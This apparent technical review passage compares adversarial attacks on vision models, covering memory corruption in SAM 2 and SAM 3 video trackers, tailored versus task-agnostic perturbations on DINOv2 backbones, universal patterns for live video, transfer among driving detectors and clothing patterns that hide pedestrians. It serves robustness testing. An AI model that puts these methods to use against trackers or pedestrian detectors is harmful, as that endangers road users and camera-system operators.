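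Recent attacks mostly target SAM 2, the video version of the Segment Anything Model, and trackers built on it. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) argue that losses written for Siamese trackers do not readily transfer to SAM 2. Their results only partly support this. FAN, an attack from the period of Siamese trackers, lowered SAM 2's tracking quality from 0.836 to 0.354 when they adapted it to perturb only the first frame. DarkSAM, designed for the original Segment Anything Model, lowered it only to 0.803.

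### How a corrupted memory carries an error forward

SAM 2 replaces the fixed template with a memory that grows as the video plays. In the first frame, the user's prompt produces a mask, and a memory encoder combines this mask with the image features. The result stays in memory permanently. For every later frame, the network computes

$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}(F_i B^\top)\,B + F_i$$

where F_i holds the features of the current frame and B the stored memories. Positions that resemble the remembered target stand out in A_i, and the decoder turns them into a mask. The memory encoder then stores this mask with the new frame's features, replacing an older entry, so a wrong mask influences the search for the next one.

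A simplified example shows when the tracker can recover. Suppose its memory holds the first frame and the three most recent ones with equal weight, and the tracker scores an object by the share of entries that match it. If one recent entry stores a similar object by mistake, the true target still scores 0.75 and the other object 0.25, so the tracker selects the target again in the next clean frame. If all three recent entries are wrong, the scores reverse, because only the first frame still matches the target. The tracker then selects the wrong object even in clean frames, and each selection replaces an old wrong entry with a new one.

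If the tracker instead returns three empty masks, the target scores 0.25 and the other object scores zero. The tracker's threshold then determines whether it finds the target again. An attack that also corrupts the first frame prevents the tracker from doing so. Attention in real trackers weights the entries unequally, but the same feedback occurs.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that this memory made SAM 2 much harder to attack than its predecessor. The DarkSAM attack lowered the original model's segmentation score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. Perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video did little damage, while corrupting the stored features of earlier frames clearly harmed the current mask.

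UAP-SAM2 optimises a universal perturbation using three losses. The first makes the object look like background to the network. The second moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame and towards those of other videos. The third makes consecutive attacked frames less similar to each other, so that the memory no longer matches the frames that follow. To avoid dependence on one prompt, the optimisation divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

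With a perturbation budget of 10 levels and point prompts, UAP-SAM2 lowered SAM 2's mIoU to between 34% and 42% on three video datasets. The best of seven adapted attacks lowered it only to between 43% and 52%. The paper's printed formulas add three losses together, but the attack works only if the loss for background confusion falls and the other two rise. A tester should check how the code combines them.

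#### One frame can be enough

Zhou and colleagues also concluded that attacking only the first frame has limited effect, but their experiment did not test this directly. They computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to all later ones, but it did little damage even with a budget of 32 levels. Gebremedhin and colleagues perturbed only the first frame, with a budget of 4 levels, and reduced tracking quality almost to zero.

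DistractAttack runs a clean and an attacked copy of the tracker in parallel and looks for distractors, regions that compete with the target. It finds them by their similarity to the target's features, in the alternative masks that the decoder produced but rejected, and where the decoder's attention falls outside the target. The attack then suppresses the target's mask, promotes the mask of the most persistent distractors, and makes the image features more similar to those distractors' features than to the target's.

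The table gives results for 104 video excerpts of 100 frames each. Quality is the average overlap between the predicted box and the true box. "Drift" is the percentage of frames in which the tracker marks something else entirely. "Not reported" is the percentage of frames in which it returns nothing although the target is visible.

| Attack | Frames perturbed | Budget | Quality | Drift | Not reported |
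|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.836 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| UAP-SAM2, adapted | all, one pattern per video | 8 | 0.689 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| DistractAttack | all, one pattern per video | 8 | 0.420 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| UAP-SAM2, adapted | first only | 4 | 0.245 | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| VOSPGD | first only | 4 | 0.172 | 2.6 | 69.5 |
| DistractAttack | first only | 4 | 0.076 | 9.3 | 65.7 |

DistractAttack causes far more drift than the other attacks, but the tracker still loses the target more often than it follows a distractor. The difference matters in a pipeline because software can react to a missing target, but not to a wrong one that looks valid.

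To find distractors, the strongest first-frame attack uses the next 19 clean frames, which an attacker on live video would not have. With the first frame alone, quality fell to 0.131, still lower than with any competing attack. The attack on all frames had not converged after the standard 10 steps. With 15 steps, quality under this attack fell from 0.420 to 0.343, while the first-frame result hardly changed.

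Perturbing only the first frame does more damage than perturbing every frame at twice the budget. Unfinished optimisation explains some of the gap. Another likely reason is that the same pattern in every frame distorts the memory and the current features in similar ways, so they still match, whereas perturbing only the first frame leaves a mismatch.

#### Separate losses for the first frame and the rest

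Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, provide evidence for this explanation. They write one loss for the first frame and another for the frames that follow, but optimise a single universal perturbation for both. In the first frame, the attack minimises

$$L_{init} = D(\tilde{E}_1, E_1^{\varnothing}) + \exp\left(-10\, D(\tilde{E}_1, E_1)\right)$$

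where D is the mean squared difference, Ẽ₁ the attacked memory entry, E₁ the clean one and E₁^∅ the entry that the encoder would produce for an empty mask. The memory moves towards "no target" and away from the real one.

Attacking the visible mask is less reliable because the encoder receives the soft values from which the mask is computed. Suppose the network marks a pixel as target when its raw score is above zero. An attack that lowers every score on the object from 5 to −0.1 produces an empty mask. But if the background scores −8, the object's outline is still clearly visible in the values that enter memory, so the tracker may find the object again later.

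For later frames, the loss reduces the spatial variance of A_i, so no position stands out. This resembles dispersion reduction in classifiers, except that it acts after the network has read from its memory.

The next table gives the score on DAVIS 2017, a video segmentation dataset, as the researchers varied which frames they trained the pattern on and which frames they added it to. The score averages mask overlap and outline accuracy. Without an attack, the model SAM 3 scores 92.2.

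| Loss used in training | Added to first frame only | Added to later frames only | Added to all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The pattern trained only on later frames worked better when the first frame stayed clean than when the attacker perturbed it too, as the mismatch explanation predicts. Training with both losses removed the disadvantage of perturbing the first frame on this dataset.

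With a perturbation budget of 10 levels, UAP-SAM2, retrained on SAM 3 under the same conditions, lowered the score to 55.4 when the user marked the target with a full mask and to 23.9 with a point. The attack by Shen and colleagues lowered it to 8.4 and 7.1, respectively. Testing only point prompts would have greatly overstated how effective UAP-SAM2 is in general. The researchers attribute the difference between the attacks to where they act. Decoder features vary with the type of prompt, but the memory entries for a mask, a point and a box are almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98.

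The newer attack's lead over UAP-SAM2 depends on the dataset. On MOSEv2, which has crowded scenes and frequent occlusion, SAM 3 scored 60.3 without an attack, 30.4 under UAP-SAM2 and 24.6 under the newer attack. The newer attack also worked on other models with a memory, such as XMem, Cutie and SAM 2.1, but the researchers optimised a separate pattern for each.

### Start, duration and recovery

Lin and colleagues argue that an attack's timing matters more than its method. A tester should therefore state which frames the attack changes and how it chooses the first one. An attack is easier when it can start as two people overlap than when it has to start at a random frame, so comparing success rates across the two cases would not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the timing.

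The video should continue after the last attacked frame. For a multi-object tracker, it should run for more than R further frames so that unmatched false tracks expire. Scoring the attacked and later frames separately shows whether the tracker recovers.

Shen and colleagues propose two measures for this, which are how far into the video the first collapse occurs and what share of frames collapse. They count a frame as collapsed if its score falls by at least half. With mask prompts on DAVIS, the first collapse under UAP-SAM2 came on average 52.5% of the way through the frames that the model normally segments, and 35.9% of those frames collapsed. Under their own attack, the first collapse came at 5.5%, and 89.2% of the frames collapsed. When they started the attack at frame 20, after the memory had filled with clean entries, 88.1% of the remaining frames collapsed, so the clean start gave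 little protection.

A tester can estimate a multi-object tracker's weak points before computing any perturbation, by deleting or shifting the detector's boxes by hand before they reach the tracker. This shows how many frames of error the tracker tolerates and which offsets it follows. If the tracker recovers from every pattern of false boxes that the detector could plausibly produce, better optimisation of the pixels won't help the attacker. But if two shifted boxes are enough to make the tracker fail, the tester still needs to check whether an attack on the detector can produce them within the perturbation budget.

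An early tracking error can decide the result for hundreds of later frames, so frames from one video are not independent trials, and 20 clips count as 20 trials however long they are. The tester should reset the tracker between runs, repeat the attack from several starting frames, and report how much the results vary across videos.

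## Comparing tailored and generic attacks at the same budget

Published comparisons of attacks often change several things at once. For example, the detector attack TOG distorted images far more than DAG did, and the CARLA tests on trackers compared a fixed flooding pattern with one that kept adapting. Neither comparison shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the task.

### Changing one choice at a time

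Suppose a tester runs SegPGD on each image, then tries a universal perturbation optimized only to disturb the backbone's features. If the second attack does less damage, the cause could be the feature loss or the use of one fixed pattern for every image. The tester can separate these effects by running each loss both per image and as a universal perturbation. To test the effect of the model, the tester repeats an attack with perturbations computed on another network and keeps everything else the same.

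For every pair of attacks, the tester should:

1. Use the same images, add the perturbation at the same stage of the pipeline, and keep these images out of the set used to compute a universal perturbation.
2. Apply the same budget and check it on the saved files, including any limit on average distortion.
3. Allow the same number of gradient computations, counting restarts, then raise it for both until neither score moves. Two losses may need different numbers of steps to reach their best result.
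4. Attack the same weights, with the same heads and thresholds.
5. Score every task, including those that the tailored attack ignores.
6. Add random noise of the same root-mean-square size as a control.

### Damage as a share of the tailored attack's

Pulfer and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on PascalVOC photographs, using DINOv2 backbones with separate heads for classification and segmentation. Their task-agnostic attack used the cosine loss on the backbone's class token, its patch tokens or both, while each tailored attack used the output of one head. All the attacks had the same average distortion target of 40 decibels.

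To express the result as one number, Pulfer and colleagues define relative efficiency:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{generic}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{tailored}} - s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where s is the score on a task. An attack with no effect gets 0%, and one that does as much damage as the tailored attack gets 100%. On the small backbone, ViT-S, segmentation fell from 81.4 to 9.2 under the tailored attack and to 11.6 under the attack on patch tokens. The losses are 72.2 and 69.8 points, so relative efficiency is 97%.

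The table gives accuracy for classification and mIoU for segmentation, with relative efficiency in brackets.

| Attack | Classification, ViT-S | Segmentation, ViT-S | Classification, ViT-B | Segmentation, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) | 11.8 (88%) | 23.5 (80%) |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) | 0.0 (100%) | 7.5 (102%) |
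| Both kinds of token | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) | 2.1 (98%) | 11.8 (96%) |
| Tailored to classification | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) | 0.0 (100%) | 14.1 (93%) |
| Tailored to segmentation | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) | 43.9 (55%) | 8.9 (100%) |

On ViT-S, the attack tailored to the segmentation head lowered mIoU by 2.4 points more than the generic attack on patch tokens. But it did much less damage to classification, where the score was 40.6 under the segmentation attack and 0.1 under the patch-token attack.

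Pulfer and colleagues conclude that tailored attacks do not transfer well to other tasks, but this holds mainly in one direction. The classification attack did 85% to 93% as much damage to segmentation as the attack designed for segmentation. The segmentation head may use the class token as well as the patch tokens, as it does in the paper's later experiments, which could explain this result. In several sample images, the classification attack also left the outlines of objects almost intact and changed only their class. This counts as a complete failure in mIoU, but a planner that needs only the locations of obstacles might still work.

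#### Why the figure can exceed 100%

On ViT-B, the attack on patch tokens did 102% as much damage to segmentation as the attack tailored to it. Both attacks work under the same constraints, so an attacker who knows the segmentation head could use the task-agnostic perturbation too. The tailored attack therefore fell short of its limit, because its search didn't find the best perturbation or because its loss tracked mIoU poorly, as losses averaged over pixels can.

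The tester can rule this out by running the tailored attack once more, starting from the finished task-agnostic perturbation, and keeping the more damaging result. The extra computation is acceptable if the aim is a reliable benchmark.

Small differences from 100% may not be meaningful. Elsewhere in the paper, Pulfer and colleagues report 11.8 instead of 9.2 for the tailored segmentation attack on ViT-S, apparently in the same setting. With that value, the relative efficiency of the attack on patch tokens rises from 97% to just over 100%.

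The choice of layer matters far more. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token in the sixth of ViT-S's 12 layers, classification accuracy stayed at 91.1%, a relative efficiency of only 5%. The same loss reached a relative efficiency of 92% in the last layer. A tester who had tried only the sixth layer would have concluded that an attacker must know the task.

Averaged over all 18 backbones, the task-agnostic attack was nearly as effective as the tailored ones. It was clearly weaker on the MAE and I-JEPA families, but it beat the tailored classification attack on DINOv2. For comparison, the paper also tested ordinary edits such as blurring and JPEG compression, which barely changed the scores, but it did not test noise of the same strength as the attacks.

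Relative efficiency also becomes uninformative when each attack reduces the score to zero. If each reduces a clean score of 80 to zero at a budget of 8 levels, relative efficiency is 100%. At one level, the tailored attack might leave a score of 20 and the generic one 50, which gives a relative efficiency of 50%. The tester should therefore compare attacks at a budget where neither reduces the score to zero, and always report the scores themselves.

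### Where knowledge of the task pays off

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2024) compares generic and tailored attacks under closely matched conditions. Every attack had a budget of 8 levels, a random start and 20 steps of 2 levels. The paper's generic attack, EmbedAttack, maximises the distance between clean and attacked features. The tailored attacks were PGD for classification, SegPGD for segmentation and DepthPGD for depth estimation. DepthPGD maximises the training loss of the head that estimates each pixel's distance from the camera. EmbedAttack uses one fact about the task, because it targets the class token for classification and the patch tokens for segmentation and depth estimation.

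Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tried a different generic loss, which acts on the attention weights in a transformer's last layer. The attack minimises

$$L_{atn} = \sum_h \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\,\tilde{A}_{h,r,c}$$

where A and Ã are the clean and attacked weights, h is one of the parallel attention heads, and r and c run over the N − 1 patch tokens. If a token's clean weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), their product with themselves is 0.66. Moving the attention to the other two tokens, with weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5), lowers it to 0.10. The loss thus draws attention away from whatever the network considered important.

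A second version of the attack also changes the final features, or embeddings. The printed formulas minimise the distance between clean and attacked embeddings, which would keep them close, so a tester should check the sign in the code.

The table combines the two studies for DINOv2. Segmentation scores are mIoU on the ADE20K dataset. Depth scores are root-mean-square errors on indoor scenes, so a higher depth score means more damage. The attention column shows results for attacks that use only the attention loss.

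| Task and backbone | No attack | EmbedAttack, 20 steps | Attention attack, 250 steps | SegPGD or DepthPGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ViT-S | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Segmentation, ViT-B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Depth, ViT-S | 0.49 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Depth, ViT-B | 0.46 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.74 |

Silva and colleagues report that their attention attack improves on SegPGD, but the difference is at most 0.002, and both scores are close to zero. Their figures for SegPGD and DepthPGD are identical to those of Kowalczuk and colleagues, so they appear to have compared 250 steps of their own attack with 20 steps of the others. Even with that advantage, the attention attack did only 48% as much damage to depth estimation as DepthPGD on ViT-S, and 39% on ViT-B. EmbedAttack did about as much damage as the attention attack with far fewer steps, so the table gives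 little reason to prefer the attention loss to an ordinary feature loss on these backbones.

Other results suggest that the best internal target depends on the task. At a budget of 2 levels, the attention loss changed the label of 86.4% of images on the classifier ViT-B/16, compared with 97.9% for the embedding loss and 99.9% for PGD with the correct labels. The attention loss was more effective than the embedding loss on image captions, where it reduced a standard measure of similarity to human captions from 1.29 to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the embedding loss. Silva and colleagues suggest that fine-grained tasks depend more on the relations between tokens, while classification needs only an overall summary of the image.

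#### Why depth differs from segmentation

Depth estimation and segmentation both produce an output for every pixel, but the tailored attack clearly did better than the generic one only on depth. This is probably because the two tasks measure error differently. In segmentation, any wrong class counts as a complete error, so the direction in which the features move hardly matters as long as they move far enough. A depth error can keep growing, but only if the features move in a direction that the depth head uses.

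For example, suppose a depth head estimates depth as 2 metres plus half the first feature, and a segmentation head changes its predicted class when the second feature rises by 5. A generic attack shifts the two features by (1, 10), which changes the class but moves the depth estimate by only half a metre. An attack tailored to depth might shift them by (4, 0), a much smaller shift, and move the estimate by 2 metres.

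DepthPGD may understate the advantage of tailored attacks. The usual form of its pixel loss counts an error that is the same everywhere on a logarithmic scale only 39% as much as an equally large error that averages out to zero. The root-mean-square error used as the score does not discount uniform errors in this way, so an attack designed for that score might do more damage. By the same reasoning, tailored attacks should have an advantage on other numerical outputs, such as box coordinates, but neither study tested this.

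Generic attacks are also limited when a question has only two possible answers. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. At 40 decibels, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions. Even if an attack removed all useful information from the image, the model would still guess about half of the yes-or-no answers correctly, whereas a tailored attack can try to make every answer wrong.

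#### Backbones trained to resist attacks

The near-tie on segmentation also disappeared when Kowalczuk and colleagues tested an encoder fine-tuned with DeACL, which trains it to keep its features stable under attack. On street scenes, mIoU fell from 0.36 to 0.31 under EmbedAttack but to 0.03 under SegPGD. On CIFAR-10 classification, accuracy fell from 91% to 73% under EmbedAttack and to 2% under PGD. EmbedAttack's relative efficiency was therefore only 15% on segmentation and 20% on classification.

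DeACL trains the encoder against attacks much like EmbedAttack, so testing with EmbedAttack shows the defence at its best. An attacker can still make small changes to the features, which can fool a head if they point in the right direction, and only the tailored attack searches for such changes. A generic attack may be enough to show that an ordinary backbone is vulnerable, but if it fails against a hardened backbone, that is weak evidence that the backbone is safe.

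### One pattern for all images or a new one for each

*Segment (Almost) Nothing* allows a direct comparison of image-specific and universal perturbations because both maximise the same distance between features of the Segment Anything Model. The test used 589 objects in 100 images, each object marked with a single point. The universal perturbations were computed from 100 other images. The last column gives relative efficiency, with the image-specific attack as the baseline.

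| Budget in levels | IoU, image-specific | IoU, universal | Universal damage as a share of image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.9 | 59.9 | – |
| 1 | 16.7 | 59.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 45.1 | 31% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 20.1 | 79% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 11.2 | 93% |

Someone who tested only at 8 levels would conclude that adapting the perturbation to each image hardly matters, while someone who tested only at 1 level would conclude that universal perturbations do not work. The gap narrows partly because the image-specific attack already had little room to improve at 1 level. Between 1 and 8 levels, it gained only 9 points, while the universal attack gained 48. The comparison is close to ideal, except that the image-specific attack used APGD and the universal attack used plain PGD, because APGD needs a fixed objective and the universal attack draws a new batch of images at every step.

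The gap at a given budget also depends on the network, as the results of TOG's universal version on two detectors showed.

Silva and colleagues list universal attacks on CLIP with a budget of 12 levels alongside image-specific attacks with a budget of 2. In one test of matching photographs to captions, the best universal attack that altered only the image kept the correct caption out of the top ten for 88.8% of photographs, compared with 99.3% for their own image-specific attack. The ranking is still informative because the universal attack did worse with six times the budget, but the size of the gap at equal budgets is unknown.

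### Computation, knowledge and live video

The image-specific attack on the Segment Anything Model needed 100 gradient computations for every image. The universal attack needed 1,000 in total (100 steps with batches of 10 images), after which attacking an image only required adding the pattern to it. The universal attack takes less total computation for more than 10 images.

On live video at 30 frames per second, the image-specific attack would require 3,000 gradient computations per second. More processors would let an attacker work on several frames at once but would not make the perturbation for any one frame ready sooner, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If a step takes 10 milliseconds, the perturbation is ready one second after the frame, when the pipeline has already processed it. A compromise between the two methods, used in the CARLA experiments on trackers,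 is to carry one perturbation forward and update it by a single step per frame.

Tailored attacks need a separate run for each task, while a task-agnostic attack needs only one for all the heads on a backbone. This can save a lot of computation if the head is bigger than the backbone. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma without computing gradients through its language model, which is much larger than the image encoder.

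| Attack | Computation | What the attacker needs | Where it has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, image-specific | Many steps per image and task, through backbone and head | Weights of the backbone and head | Worst case for one task, numerical outputs, hardened backbones |
| Task-agnostic, image-specific | Many steps per image, through the backbone only | Weights of the backbone | Several tasks at once, unknown or very large heads |
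| Universal, with either loss | One long computation, then one addition per frame | As for the chosen loss, plus sample images | Live video, at budgets of roughly 4 levels or more |

A tester usually works with recorded video and has time to run image-specific attacks. The results of those attacks set the worst case, while the universal attack better indicates what someone who can add a signal to a live camera feed could achieve. The limit of 4 levels comes from one model and will differ for others.

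### Models trained end to end

The DINOv2 results come from heads trained on a frozen backbone. The heads Kowalczuk and colleagues used are single linear layers, which can do little to compensate when the features change. In a pipeline trained end to end, the backbone adapts to its tasks, and a deeper head may compensate for some changes and introduce weaknesses of its own. Relative efficiency near 100% on a frozen backbone may therefore not hold in such a pipeline. The tester should recompute both attacks on the final weights, because perturbations computed on the public backbone lose most of their effect after full fine-tuning.

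In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ranked eight pretrained networks by how much accuracy they lost under attack on ImageNet, then ranked them again after adapting them to other image collections. When the backbones were frozen during adaptation, the two rankings largely agreed for both image-specific and universal attacks. After full fine-tuning, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.88 for universal perturbations but 0.12 for image-specific ones.

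Çağatan and colleagues infer that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves in place. If so, a universal baseline measured on the public backbone is more informative about the final system than an image-specific one. However, eight networks are too few for a precise estimate, and a correlation of 0.12 could be compatible with a fairly strong relationship. The rankings also compare backbones with one another, not tailored losses with generic ones.

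A backbone's robustness in classification did not predict its robustness in segmentation. With frozen backbones, all eight networks lost between 73% and 78% of their mIoU on PascalVOC, regardless of their rank on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly hit the segmentation module. The uniform losses might also mean that the attacks were strong enough to hide any differences. Training the backbone along with the Faster R-CNN person detector changed how the backbones ranked. The loss of mAP rose from 79% to 89% for the backbone pretrained with labels, but fell from 76% to 72% for the SwAV backbone.

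Many driving systems train one backbone jointly with several heads, which permits an attack between the tailored and the task-agnostic kind. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes attacks on one task of such a model from attacks on several. For the second kind, the attacker can maximise a weighted sum of the task losses:

$$L_{all} = \sum_{c=1}^{M} \lambda_c L_c$$

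where M is the number of tasks and λ_c the weight of task c. This attack needs all the heads, but every part of the perturbation works towards an error in some output. The weights matter because a depth loss of 2 would otherwise drown out a segmentation loss of 0.2.

In a jointly trained model, an attack on one task can also affect the others. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes earlier experiments that found this effect, and uses it to attack a task indirectly. A tester with a jointly trained pipeline should therefore run attacks on the summed loss and the feature loss, plus one tailored attack per head, and score every output for each attack.

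## Measuring transfer between models, tasks and pipelines

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another model, the source, and hope it transfers to the target. How well this works depends on what the two models have in common. Published results range from almost complete transfer to almost none, partly because the tests differ widely.

### Why perturbations transfer

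Suppose an attacker takes one FGSM step along the signs of the source's gradient, g_s. The target has a different gradient, g_t. For a small step, the rise in the target's loss, as a share of the largest rise that any step of this size could cause, is about

$$R = \frac{\sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

where i runs over the pixel values. R is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign everywhere, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they mostly conflict. If the signs agree at pixels that carry 60% of the target's gradient, R is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2.

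A shared backbone can align the gradients of two heads that use its features differently. Suppose a backbone has two features, each depending on a different pixel, and the first responds ten times as strongly as the second. One head's gradient with respect to the features is (1, 1) and the other's is (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. With respect to the pixels, the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. The pixel changes that affect the backbone most dominate both gradients, so an attack on one head also affects the other.

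### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how every perturbation affects every model. To build one, the tester should:

1. Choose models that share a backbone but not a task, and others that share a task but not a backbone.
2. Attack the same images on each source, with budget and steps matched as in any comparison of attacks.
3. Score every target on every set of attacked images. The results for each model under its own attack form the diagonal.
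4. Add the scores for clean images and for random noise.

Because the targets start from different clean scores, the tester can express transfer from source s to target t as a relative efficiency, with the target's own attack as the baseline:

$$T_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{clean}_t - \text{score}_{s \to t}}{\text{clean}_t - \text{score}_{t \to t}}$$

If a target falls from 40 to 30 under a transferred attack and to zero under its own, transfer is 25%.

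### Eleven driving models

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a transfer matrix at Qualcomm for six object detectors and five instance segmentation networks, which outline each object separately. They needed it for a defence that compares the outputs of two models. All eleven models were fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100K. The researchers attacked 1,000 images for each model, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels.

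The table shows mAP for part of the matrix. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are detectors, while Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are segmentation networks. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional backbones with 50 and 101 layers, and Swin is a transformer.

| Target | No attack | Source: Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Source: Faster R-CNN, Swin | Source: Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Source: Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
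| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 18.4 | 8.8 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 22.4 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 7.1 | 23.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 13.4 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

The perturbation computed on the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN lowered the ResNet-50 segmentation network from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP, a loss of 92%. The perturbation computed on the Swin version of the same detector lowered the ResNet-50 version from 30.2 to 18.4, a loss of 39%. The full matrix shows the same pattern, with the target losing an average of 80% of its mAP in the 18 pairs with the same backbone but different tasks, and 51% in the 26 pairs with the same task but different types of backbone. Sharing a backbone therefore mattered more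 than sharing a task, as Chen and colleagues also conclude.

The main exception is Mask2Former. Its perturbation lowered the Swin detector's score only from 31.8 to 22.4, although both models use a Swin backbone. The attack on Mask2Former was also the least effective against the model it was made for, so a poor search for the perturbation may partly explain the weak transfer.

Transfer also depends on the source model's head. Perturbations computed on RetinaNet with ResNet-50 did more damage to the other nine models than those computed on Faster R-CNN with the same backbone. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Faster R-CNN's perturbation reduced Mask R-CNN's mAP by 92%, while the reverse attack reduced Faster R-CNN's by 71%. One possible reason is that the segmentation networks were easier to disturb because BDD100K has only 7,000 training images for instance segmentation,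 compared with 70,000 for detection.

The two tasks are also closely related. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra head for outlines, so the matrix provides little evidence about transfer to a task such as depth estimation.

Chen and colleagues ran no random-noise control, but in *Cross-Task Attack*, Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) found that Gaussian noise with a limit of 16 levels lowered a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs from 51.2 to 44.7 mAP, a 13% loss. If noise has a similar effect on the driving models, the 39% loss is mostly transfer. The 17% to 20% that the ResNet detectors lost under Mask2Former's perturbation may be little more than the effect of noise.

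### The same architecture is not enough

Pulfer and colleagues found much less transfer. They tested perturbations from each of their 18 backbones on the others, and transfer was rare, with no clear pattern. Several of these backbones had an identical transformer architecture and differed only in how they were trained. Transfer was more likely between backbones of different sizes trained with the same method, but even then it was inconsistent.

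The smaller distortion explains only part of the difference. Pulfer and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels, while the driving tests allowed up to 16. But Chen and colleagues also tested smaller budgets on one pair of models. At 4 levels, the attack was weaker on both models but still transferred between them, with the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN losing 38% of its mAP and Mask R-CNN losing 32%. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, however, attacks that almost completely disabled the source model often left the target working.

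The models' weights are a more likely explanation. The ResNet-50 models in the driving tests probably started from the same or similar public weights, and their developers then trained them on similar scenes for related tasks. They may therefore have learned similar features, which a shared architecture alone does not guarantee.

#### What fine-tuning changes

Pulfer and colleagues also computed perturbations on three public backbones and tried them on fine-tuned copies. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small correction:

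$$W' = W + BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices, with width 8 in this experiment. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, they together contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. The researchers added corrections only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

The table gives classification accuracy under attack.

| Backbone and attack | Original model | After low-rank fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
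|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, task-agnostic | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2, tailored | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE, task-agnostic | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE, tailored | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN, task-agnostic | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN, tailored | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

Low-rank fine-tuning offered almost no protection, whereas full fine-tuning blocked most of the transfer. The table lists no clean accuracy for the fine-tuned models, so the remaining damage is uncertain. However, the test images belong to ten easily distinguished classes, on which these models would normally score close to 100%. An accuracy of 76% under attack therefore suggests that some transfer remained. The tailored attacks transferred slightly better than the task-agnostic ones, but the task was classification both before and after fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't test transfer between tasks.

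In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector with a backbone fine-tuned from CLIP's. With a budget of 8 levels, PGD on DenseCLIP lowered its mAP from 24.0 to zero. On the same images, the original CLIP still ranked the correct caption first 42.1% of the time, down from 46.2%. An attack on CLIP lowered its caption accuracy to 0.1% but DenseCLIP's mAP only to 20.3.

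These results seem to conflict with the driving matrix, whose models were also fine-tuned. The difference may be that Pulfer, Liu and their colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the public original, while Chen and colleagues compared models that had all been adapted to driving. Testing a perturbation computed on the public ResNet-50 against the driving models would help settle this, but the matrix does not include that test. Until that is tested, testers should not treat a failed attack from the public backbone as proof of safety, because an attacker could fine-tune a copy on similar images and use that as the source.

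### Transfer between detector families

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians from high-mounted roadside cameras. They computed patterns on several detectors and tested each pattern on the other detectors. Deformable DETR is a detection transformer in which each position attends to only a few others.

| Source | Target | Attack success rate |
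|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4% to 30% |
| YOLO versions | Deformable DETR | 16% to 62% |
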